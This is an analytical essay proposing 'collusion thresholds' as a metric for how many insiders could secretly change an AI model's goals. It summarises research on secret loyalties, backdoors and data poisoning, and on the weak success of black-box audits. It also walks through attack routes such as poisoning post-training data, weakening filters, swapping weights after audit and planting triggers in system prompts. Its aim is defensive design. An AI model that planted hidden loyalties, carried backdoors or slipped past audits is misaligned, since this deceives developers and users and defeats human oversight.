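# Collusion thresholds as a design metric for AI lab role structures

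## What a collusion threshold is and why AI developers might measure it

An AI developer's collusion threshold is the smallest number of people who could together change a model's goals without anyone else detecting it. Suppose one engineer at a small company can both add examples to a model's training data and approve the additions. If nobody else looks at the data, the engineer can change how the model behaves without any colleague knowing, so the threshold is one. If the company then requires a second employee to approve every addition, the engineer has to win that colleague over, and the threshold rises to two.

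The second approver raises the threshold only if he or she would notice something wrong. An employee who signs off on ten thousand examples without reading them does not need to be part of the plan, so the threshold stays at one. A colleague who cannot approve changes can also raise the threshold if he or she would notice them. If a third employee regularly scans the finished data and would spot the new examples, the group has to include that employee or someone who can switch off the scan.

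### How a model gets its goals

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and with a reward signal, a score that is higher for better outputs. The developer then releases the model, usually to its own staff first and to customers later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's safeguards in roughly this order, under research, internal deployment and external deployment.

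People make decisions at every stage of developing a model, such as which documents to keep, which answers to reward, and whether the model is ready to release. A permission is the power to carry out one of these decisions. A route is a set of permissions that together are enough to change a model's goals secretly.

"Goals" here means the ends that a model's behaviour tends to serve across many situations, and the count does not depend on whether a model wants anything. A change of goals lasts longer than a wrong answer or an odd instruction in a single conversation because it is normally stored in the model's weights. Developers often make such changes openly. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and trains them on it. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its earlier safety commitments, the company may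 also train on further guidelines and human preference labels that it does not publish, so reading the constitution is not enough to learn everything that shaped a given model.

Research on covert changes has concentrated on secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state, an executive at the AI company or some other powerful party. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty on purpose.

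That condition matters for borderline cases. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If so, the model favoured one person's opinions without disclosure, but it did not have a secret loyalty in the full sense. The definition also excludes open loyalties, such as a directive in a published description of the model's intended behaviour. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.

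Secret loyalties differ in what triggers them and what the model then does. A narrow one might make a model insert a particular flaw into the code it is writing when it sees a password. A model with a broad one would look for chances to help its principal in every situation and choose its own means. The engineer in the opening example could try to create either kind by data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) takes this as its main threat, with a seizure of power as the eventual aim.

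### Why a small group might be enough

Insiders have advantages that outside attackers lack. In its table of attackers, *AI Integrity* (2026) lists an insider's legitimate access, knowledge of the company's systems and direct contact with training infrastructure and data. It also lists a constraint, which is that an insider has only one person's access and expertise. How much this constraint protects a company depends on how the company divides its permissions. It gives no protection against the best-placed employee at a company with a threshold of one.

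*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that very small groups are a cause for concern. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, but even those needed the cooperation of hundreds of soldiers. According to the paper, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

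AI workers could remove the need for this cooperation. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed one person, that person would need to persuade far fewer people. The same applies inside an AI company. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model today needs engineers to build it, and any of them might object or talk. Once AI systems do the engineering, the executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems that governments and armies use. Davidson and his co-authors consider company leaders the most likely culprits for this reason.

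One of their scenarios can begin without a plot. A company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The finished system then follows legal but unethical orders, which could later include an order to build a secret loyalty into its successor.

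The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar said at the time. It also depends on how AI workers would respond to such an order. The three recommend that developers build AI research systems to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties, and a workforce that reliably refused would itself be a check. Whether secret loyalties could be detected is also disputed. The three accept that methods for finding them may improve along with methods for hiding them, but worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data and the inner workings of its models.

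In 2025, it was still thought to be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a great deal of technical work. Both reasons have since weakened.

The main evidence on discovery comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained small, openly available models of three sizes to favour a particular politician under specific conditions. They then ran a range of black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs, at five levels of access and prior information. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the loyalty served, but it remained low overall. The experiment covers only small models and a narrow loyalty, so the results may not hold for a leading model. Monitoring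 the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples. It therefore matters who controls the monitoring, because a person who can both add examples and skip the check can bypass the strongest defence in the experiment.

The technical work has changed even more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that people review less than 0.01 per cent of internal AI agent activity. People still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. A conspirator therefore needs the labour of fewer colleagues than in 2025, but the number whose approval is needed has probably fallen less. These figures describe current practice, while the coup that Davidson and his colleagues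 fear is still hypothetical.

### Where the idea of requiring several people comes from

Banks and armies used the two-man rule long before computer scientists did. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace its first appearance in computer security to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to Roger Needham, who pointed out in 1973 that a mechanism with two keys is more robust and flexible than one with a single key. With two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. The second key also protects against honest mistakes, so a company has a reason to want a second approver even where it trusts its staff.

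In 1987 Clark and Wilson made the principle, by then known as separation of duty, one of two main mechanisms in their security policy for commercial computing. In their example, a company buys goods in four steps: ordering the goods and recording the order, checking the invoice against the order, confirming that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and authorising payment. An employee who controlled all four steps could pay a supplier for goods that nobody had ordered or received. Li and colleagues note that the business may not need a different person for every step. It could instead require at least three people across the four steps and forbid anyone to authorise payment for goods they had ordered.

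Clark and Wilson also explained that the computer could not do this job alone because it has no sensors in the warehouse and so cannot confirm that its records match the world. Dividing the operation among several people makes up for this, because a false record then has to get past somebody who has seen the goods or the paperwork. Software has a similar limitation with training data. It can easily confirm that a file of examples has the right format and came from an authorised account, but it is harder to judge whether the examples teach what the company intends. Somebody has to make that judgement or answer for the AI system that does.

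Sandhu and Jajodia used the word "collusion" in 1990, when they wrote that a chain of events affecting a company's assets must involve different individuals at key points, so that "without their collusion the overall chain cannot take effect". In Li and colleagues' general form, a task has *n* steps and the policy requires at least *k* different people to complete it, where *k* is no larger than *n*. One way to enforce this is to assign permissions so that no *k* − 1 people together hold all the permissions the task requires.

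A collusion threshold is the smallest number of people who could together complete a task, in this case a covert change to a model's goals. A security officer writing a policy chooses *k* and then arranges permissions to fit, whereas an analyst measuring a threshold works out the number from the existing permissions. There may be several ways to make the change, and the one that needs the fewest people determines the threshold.

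### Nominal and effective thresholds

The collusion threshold depends on which facts about the company are considered. The nominal threshold is based on written role assignments alone. At the company with the two-person rule it is two, because on paper one employee has the power to add data and another has the power to approve it. The effective threshold also accounts for overlapping roles, authority over others, and people who help without knowing it. If the engineer manages the approver and can insist on a signature, or also holds the approver's role through some forgotten arrangement, the effective threshold is one, even though the documents look the same.

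The same gap can appear when permissions change over time. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order goods and then receives the permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, an engineer who adds training data in March and in June joins the team that approves it could approve their own data if it is still waiting. Someone who checked the permissions on any single day would conclude that this takes two people, when one is enough. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished tasks when a permission moves from one person to another, or keeping a history of who did what.

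"Collusion threshold" is not an established term. An essay on AI-enabled coups, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, uses "minimum viable coalition" for the smallest group that could cause targeted political disruption, in that case with the help of an AI system skilled at hacking. A collusion threshold is a number of people, but in AI safety work "collusion" can also mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, such as trading programs, as it does in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

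No AI developer appears to have published its own collusion threshold, under that name or any other, as of December 2026. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic announced a related aim of having centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and using AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. One stated purpose is to ensure that nobody has manipulated its models' training. Such records could raise the effective threshold, provided the people making a change cannot also edit the records or disable the analysis. They would also show who actually uses which permissions, which an analyst would need for a realistic count. The public roadmap does not include a threshold figure. It omits some material, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, and a developer that had counted its threshold might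 withhold a low figure for the same reason.

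## The routes by which insiders could change a model's goals

A collusion threshold is the smallest number of insiders who could change a model's goals by any route, so missing a route can make it look higher than it is. Suppose a company requires three people to add examples to its training data, but one engineer can replace the finished model with another. The threshold is one, but an analyst who overlooked the replacement would report three.

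*AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, sorts attacks by their effect on the model. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, but doesn't change its goals. Performance tests usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and Banerjee and Aarne describe three kinds. A systematic bias slants the model's answers on a subject such as Chinese politics, and evaluators can discover the bias by asking about that subject repeatedly. A model with a basic backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase or setting triggers harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty serves the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider sophisticated loyalties the most serious long-term threat, though they judged that existing models could not yet scheme for somebody in this way.

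A basic backdoor, which only makes a model drop its safety rules when it reads a password, is a borderline case for the count. The essay *Secretly loyal AIs* excludes such a model from its definition, while Forethought's note on data poisoning treats the backdoor as a possible first step. An insider could use the unlocked model to build a secret loyalty into its successor, and could take over AI monitors that might otherwise report the attempt. An analyst should therefore list these backdoors too, because they can reduce the number of colleagues an insider needs for a more serious change later.

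### Six routes

The table lists six places where someone could change a model's goals. An outsider who steals an employee's account counts as an insider here.

| Route | Who has to act | Main check | Does it require insider access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can get text into the collection | Data filters and records of where text came from | No |
| Post-training data | Staff or contractors who write, generate or select examples and rewards | A second reviewer and monitoring of the dataset | Usually |
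| Data filters | Engineers who build or update the filters | Approval by several people and tests with known bad samples | Yes |
| Written specification of values | Staff who draft or approve the text, or turn it into training data | Comparison of the approved text with the one in use | Yes |
| Finished weights | Staff who can load a model onto the company's servers | Comparison of the running model with the approved one | Yes |
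| System prompt | Staff who can edit the model's standing instructions | Approval and logging of edits | Yes |

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, so an outsider can plant documents there without help. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Outsiders cannot control whether the company's filters will remove the text or whether it will affect the model as they hope. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether such an indirect method could create a sophisticated loyalty. An employee who helps select the data has more control. Where an outsider can complete the route alone, the number of insiders needed is zero, and the company cannot raise it by dividing up the job of selecting data, so it needs a check that catches the planted text.

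Post-training data is smaller, mostly private and closer to the behaviour that users see. Tampering with it usually takes an insider. However, an outside supplier could tamper with examples it sells to the company, and if the company trains on users' ratings, a coordinated group of users could gradually shift the model by rewarding the answers they want. Insiders can also study the filters that the data has to pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks to come from outside. People who work on training data increasingly do so through software. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents now generate and filter pretraining data and supply reward signals in post-training.

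Weakening a filter can remove the check on both data routes, though somebody still has to supply the harmful data to change the model. An engineer could substitute a less accurate filter or interfere with a filter's development. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens content, while weakening it so little that testers could miss the change. To protect filters, *AI Integrity* recommends having several people approve updates, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and planting known bad samples to see whether the filter still catches them. It also suggests dividing the filters among teams so that no employee understands them all. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this may produce worse filters, and that it concentrates power in the few researchers who do know the whole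 system.

The written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution, affects a model only when the company trains on it. Someone could alter the text, or the examples or grading instructions that staff derive from it. An edit to a published document is hard to hide because employees and outsiders can read it, but unpublished guidelines have fewer readers. The most useful check is probably a comparison of the text the company approved with the text it actually trains on, made by someone who controls neither. The poisoning experiments described below do not test this route, so its difficulty is a matter of judgement.

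An insider can bypass the approved model's training process by training a different model separately and substituting it for the finished one. Cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, causes a sudden drop in performance visible in developers' records, but a carefully trained replacement may not. The standard defence is a hash, a short code that changes if the file it is computed from is altered. Staff record the approved model's hash and compare it with that of the model on the servers. This works less well during training, because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version for comparison. *AI Integrity* also recommends that several people authorise each deployment and that somebody independent confirm that the hashes match.

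Forethought's January 2026 note divides companies by which of these protections they have. The best-protected companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt, and audit the trained model. Weaker companies do not track the data, and the weakest rely on audits alone. Its author suspected that leading developers were in the weakest group. If so, swapping in a disloyal model is probably the easiest route, because the replacement is never audited. The note is presented as rough and includes no survey of companies, so its placement of leading developers is an informed guess about practice at the time.

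A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. An insider who can edit it can change what the model does without touching the weights, and the change lasts until somebody removes it. Because the prompt is in plain language, an honest colleague who reads it has a good chance of noticing an instruction to favour someone. A much less conspicuous edit could add the password for a backdoor planted earlier in the weights. This requires access to both training and deployment, so a company that gives those jobs to different people may force the insider to recruit an accomplice. The insider would not need access to deployment if the backdoor's trigger occurred naturally in the model's work.

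### How much tampering it takes

An attack that requires a lot of poisoned data may need more people, or attract more attention, than one that requires little. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

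The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One employee could easily produce 250 documents in the course of normal work, so this kind of conspiracy needs no extra people to produce the data.

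Filters increase the amount of poisoned text an outsider must plant. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) and a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned material. An attacker who needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each to get through must plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the total. An insider who can add data after filtering avoids the thousandfold increase, which is one reason to count the people who control the order in which data is added and filtered.

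The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean data could weaken one of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested survival in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

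When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The trigger in that test was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, so nobody had to insert a password later. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable. Tests of general ability did not reveal the backdoor. But the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger and the amount of poison. A rare string of characters worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests, and on 1.4 per cent in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents. At the same average document length, the 0.1 per cent rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents.

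These attacks didn't need an insider, but they didn't produce a secret loyalty either. A simple backdoor links a cue to a response, and the attacker chooses both in advance. A loyal model has to identify its principal's interests in situations the attacker never described, and choose actions that would help. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour as durably if it involved more than a memorised string.

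*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* gives the most direct comparison between training a model to respond to a fixed trigger and training it to be loyal to someone. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a politician whenever it saw a fixed sentence, and after 896 training examples it did so every time. Teaching the same base model a narrow loyalty to the politician took about 60,000 conversations, roughly 67 times as much data, and the loyalty appeared in only about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it. A larger model might need less data because it has already learned a great deal about prominent people and their goals, so training would only have to connect that knowledge to a disposition to help them. Nobody has established how much data a broad loyalty would take in a leading model, and the figure of 250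 documents is not an estimate of it.

### How well audits and data monitoring work

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment shows which checks would have stopped a conspirator. They fine-tuned openly available Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In some training conversations, the user held extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user lacked those views or the views favoured a different politician, and the model refused. The training worked about equally well at all three sizes. In new conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician, the models showed loyalty to that politician about 70 per cent of the time. They did so in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

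Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed black-box techniques. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its supposedly private planning notes, had it continue text outside the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits automatically. The auditor's knowledge increased over five levels:

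1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The loyalty appears under a particular condition, which the auditor knows.
4. The loyalty serves a particular politician, whom the auditor knows, but the condition is unknown.
5. The auditor knows both the politician and the condition.

The fixed techniques detected nothing at the first three levels, in 30 attempts per technique on each model. Petri could not reliably distinguish the trained models from untouched ones at those levels either. Once the auditor knew who the politician was, the highest detection rate on the three main models was 17 per cent, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. At the fifth level, human reviewers of Petri's transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of audits. That result is hard to interpret because the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking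 answers in 70 per cent of its audits.

An auditor who suspected the right person could make use of a 17 per cent success rate per attempt by repeating the question. To test everyone, Lamerton and Roger suggest trying each plausible principal with each plausible condition, at perhaps 20 automated audits per pair. With 100 principals and 50 conditions, that would come to 100,000 audits.

The two researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mostly harmless conversations. They kept each model's exposure to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and lowered the poisoned share by adding harmless data. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, to score 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset for signs of concern.

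| Poisoned share of data | Loyal behaviour when the condition was met | Conversations given the top concern score | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The loyalty persisted when the poisoned data was diluted, and output-only audits became weaker still. Even when auditors knew the politician's identity, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts. The data monitor still found at least one poisoned conversation in every sample. Lamerton and Roger note that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation, and they call monitoring a primary line of defence. The percentages are based on only fifteen flagged conversations, though, so they are a poor measure of exact accuracy.

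False alarms may matter more in practice. Each sample of 100 contained two harmless conversations with the top score. At that rate, a dataset of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and a company that ignored most of them could also ignore real ones.

Some poisoned data also looks harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created a dataset that still gave models a hidden preference after each of 11 defences was applied to the data, including one that rewrote every answer. Audits of the trained model sometimes revealed the attack. Unlike with the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so an insider might need to control a large part of a dataset.

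The way a company divides up its data can create a further gap. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the new model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, a model trained on both sets answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the user's message contained a particular name. They attribute this to the contrast between the two sets, which led the model to associate German with the name because it appeared only in the first set. Similar mixing increased a model's rate of harmful answers from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent under one type of instruction. Two honest reviewers who each examined only one dataset could therefore approve a harmful combination.

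### When a check adds to the count

These results matter for the threshold because its definition requires the change to go undetected. Conspirators have to get past every auditor and data monitor on their route, either because the check fails or because the people who run it join them. A check adds to the count if it meets three conditions:

- It would reveal the change if the people responsible for it did their jobs honestly.
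- Someone outside the group would learn of the result.
- Nobody already in the group could switch the check off, alter it or avoid it.

If all three conditions hold, the group has to recruit whoever can defeat the check. This is usually one person, or two if two people independently examine the same data and either would notice the problem. If any condition fails, the check adds nobody to the group. An approver who signs without looking fails the first condition, and a log that nobody outside the group reads fails the second.

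The same check can therefore raise the collusion threshold on one route and not on another. A data monitor that covers the full training mixture, with staff who investigate its flags, should add one person to the threshold if the route uses openly suspicious conversations like Lamerton and Roger's. It may add nobody if the poisoned data resembles that of Draganov and colleagues. An auditor who sees only outputs and has no particular principal in mind adds nobody against the narrow loyalty in the experiment. Neither check raises the threshold for someone who can replace the weights after the audit, but an independent comparison of hashes does.

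Many checks work only some of the time, so the analyst also has to decide how much risk the conspirators would accept. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of revealing a change. Together they would reveal it 87.5 per cent of the time, so a group willing to accept a 50 per cent chance of discovery would have to recruit the people responsible for two of them. If there were only one check, the group would not have to recruit anybody. The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. Two monitors that run on the same AI model will probably miss many of the same cases, so the second may add very little.

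In a hypothetical company, one engineer adds post-training data, a colleague approves it, a third employee runs the data monitor and a fourth audits the finished model. Changing the model's goals through the data would require all four to collude if every check worked. If the approver does not read the data and the auditor has no idea whom to suspect, it requires only the engineer and the employee who runs the monitor. If the engineer can also replace the finished weights without anyone comparing them with the approved version, the threshold is one. The company would then gain more from an independent check on the weights than from a second data monitor.

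## Counting the smallest group that can complete a route

An analyst who knows which permissions a route requires and which employees hold them still has to find the smallest group whose members together hold them all. Computer-security research on separation of duties provides a definition and a method for this task.

### The *k*-of-*n* policy

Li and colleagues write their separation-of-duty policy as ssod({p₁, …, pₙ}, *k*), where the p's are the permissions a task requires and *k* is the minimum number of people it should take, which must be at least two. The policy holds when no group of fewer than *k* people has all *n* permissions between them.

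Li and colleagues illustrate the policy with the four purchasing steps from Clark and Wilson. The company wants each purchase to involve at least three people. Alice has roles in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob has roles in accounting and quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Carl, an engineer, can only place orders. Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them, so the policy fails for *k* = 3. It holds for *k* = 2, because none of the three can complete the purchase alone.

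The threshold of a route is the largest *k* for which the policy holds, or one if a single person has every permission. It is also the size of the smallest group whose combined permissions include everything on the route. Computer scientists call the search for such a group the minimum set cover problem. Given a list of items and a collection of sets, the aim is to include every item using as few sets as possible. Here the items are the permissions on the route, and each employee is a set of permissions. If P(*u*) stands for the permissions of employee *u*, the threshold of a route R is:

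t(R) = the smallest size of a group G such that R ⊆ ⋃ P(*u*), taken over all *u* in G

A group never needs more than one person per permission, so a route with three permissions has a threshold of at most three, however many people the company employs. The power to pass or disable a check counts as a permission if the check would otherwise expose the change.

The developer's threshold is the smallest t(R) over all its routes. For several tasks, Li and colleagues similarly call a system safe with respect to a set of policies only if every policy holds. A developer that wants a threshold of four has to satisfy the policy for *k* = 4 on every route, because conspirators need only one route on which it fails.

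### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 employees and has closed all but two routes. On route A, conspirators change the model through its post-training data. On route B, they replace the model's weights after the audit. Each permission has one holder.

| Route | Permission | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| A: post-training data | Add data | Ana |
| A | Approve data | Ben |
| A | Launch the training run | Chloe |
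| A | Sign off the audit | Dev |
| B: swapping weights after the audit | Write to the weight store | Emil |
| B | Approve the release | Farah |
| B | Clear the integrity check | Goran |

Route A takes four people and route B takes three, so the developer's threshold is three. Emil, Farah and Goran do not need Dev's help, because Dev audits the original model and Emil replaces it afterwards.

Now suppose management is worried about poisoned data and requires a fifth signature on route A, from a new reviewer, Hugo. Route A now takes five people, but the threshold is still three because route B has not changed. If management had made Hugo a second release approver on route B instead, both routes would take four people and the threshold would be four.

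| Change | Route A | Route B | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| New signature on route A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| New signature on route B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New signatures on both, from different people | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The developer could also reach four by closing route B altogether. Beyond four, it would have to strengthen both routes to gain anything.

A group with permissions from different routes may not be able to complete any of them. Ana, Ben and Farah are also three people, but they cannot complete either route. Sometimes permissions from different routes do combine into a working one, as with a backdoor in the weights and its password in the system prompt. The analyst has to list such a combination as a separate route, or else will leave it out of the count.

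### How hard the exact count is

In the example, anyone can read the smallest group off the table. At a real company, one employee may hold several of the permissions and dozens may hold the same one, so the smallest group is harder to see. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a company satisfies its separation-of-duty policies is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

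A yes-or-no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. To prove that a company does not satisfy its policy, one can name *k* − 1 employees whose combined permissions include everything on the list. Proving a "yes" is harder because it requires ruling out every possible group, and nobody knows a way to do this that is always short. "Complete" means that the question is at least as hard as any other in the class.

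The proof shows that a fast way to check these policies would also be a fast way to solve set cover. Take any set cover problem and ask whether *B* of its sets can include every item:

1. Turn each item into a permission.
2. Turn each set into an employee who holds the corresponding permissions.
3. Set *k* to *B* + 1.

The policy fails exactly when *B* sets are enough. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that set cover is NP-complete, so a fast method for every set cover problem would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

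Recent advances in algorithms have not changed this. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a related logic problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists a version of set cover among the problems that can be solved faster as a result. But Li and colleagues' proof does not rely on the conjecture. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that unless P = NP, NP-complete problems still have no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's length).

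For an AI developer, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Li and colleagues point out that the running time of a straightforward search grows exponentially only in *k*, and the thresholds of interest are small. To check whether one person is enough, a program looks at each employee's permissions in turn. To check whether any three of 2,000 employees are enough, it has to test about 1.33 billion groups (2,000 × 1,999 × 1,998 ÷ 6). The times below assume a program that tests 100 million groups a second.

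| Group size | Groups among 2,000 employees | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Under a millisecond |
| 2 | 1,999,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 1.33 billion | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 665 billion | 1.8 hours |
| 5 | 265 trillion | 31 days |

Confirming that the example developer's threshold is three takes even less work than the third row suggests, because the program only has to rule out every pair on both routes and then find one group of three that succeeds. The check would take longer for a larger organisation. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. It would have 10.7 trillion groups of three, and the same program would take about 30 hours.

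Most of this work is unnecessary because many employees are interchangeable in the count. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) studied whether a company can assign permissions while satisfying all its constraints. It sorted users with identical permissions into "families". With *n* permissions there are at most 2ⁿ families, however many people the company employs.

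The same grouping works for collusion thresholds. Route A has four permissions, so there are at most 16 families, including one whose members hold none of the four. Excluding that family leaves at most 15. The smallest group never includes two people from one family, because the second would add no new permissions. There are therefore at most 455 combinations of three families to test, compared with 1.33 billion groups of three employees. Searching over all seven permissions in the example would involve at most 127 useful families and 333,375 combinations of three.

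A program can also find larger groups if the route is short. For a route with 20 permissions, it can build a table with one entry for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of permissions, and record in each entry the size of the smallest group that together holds them all. The entry for all 20 permissions is the threshold, whatever its size.

The company has to repeat the count whenever someone gains a permission on a route. Li and colleagues compare counting with a common alternative, which is to forbid anyone to hold certain pairs of roles. A computer can quickly check one employee against such rules, but verifying that the rules guarantee the policy is much harder. They proved that this is coNP-complete even when the policy only requires that no single person can complete the task. They conclude that, on complexity alone, counting directly is better when *k* is small. They think generating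 the rules from the policy is more promising still, since nobody then has to verify them.

### Why an approximate count can mislead

An analyst dealing with hundreds of finely divided permissions might use an approximation. The simplest is the greedy method, which starts with the employee who holds the most permissions needed for the route. It then repeatedly adds whoever holds the most of the missing permissions, until the group can complete the route.

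Suppose a route at another company has six permissions, divided among three employees:

- Ines can add data, approve data and launch the training run.
- Jonas can sign off the audit, approve the release and clear the integrity check.
- Kira can add data, approve data, sign off the audit and approve the release.

The greedy method picks Kira first, because she holds four of the six. Only Ines can launch the run and only Jonas can clear the integrity check, so the method adds both and reports a group of three. But Ines and Jonas could complete the route without Kira, so the true threshold is two.

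The greedy method always finds a group that can complete the route, so the size of that group is an upper limit on the threshold. But it may miss a smaller group, and the company would then believe it was safer than it is.

The greedy group is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*s* times as large as the smallest group, where *s* is the largest number of the route's permissions that any one employee holds. Kira holds the most, four, so the factor is about 2.08. Dividing the greedy answer of three by 2.08 gives 1.44, so the threshold must be at least two. An analyst who can only run the greedy method should report the lower figure, two.

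Linear programming gives a figure that never exceeds the true threshold. The analyst assigns each employee a number between 0 and 1 for how fully they take part. For each permission, the numbers of all the employees who hold it must add up to at least 1. A computer then finds the numbers with the smallest total. If every number had to be exactly 0 or 1, that total would be the threshold. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier to solve, and it can't raise the total, because every real group is still a possible solution. The threshold is a whole number, so the analyst can round the result up.

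At Ines's company, the result is exact. Only Ines can launch the run and only Jonas can clear the integrity check, so each must have a 1. Kira can have a 0, which makes the total two.

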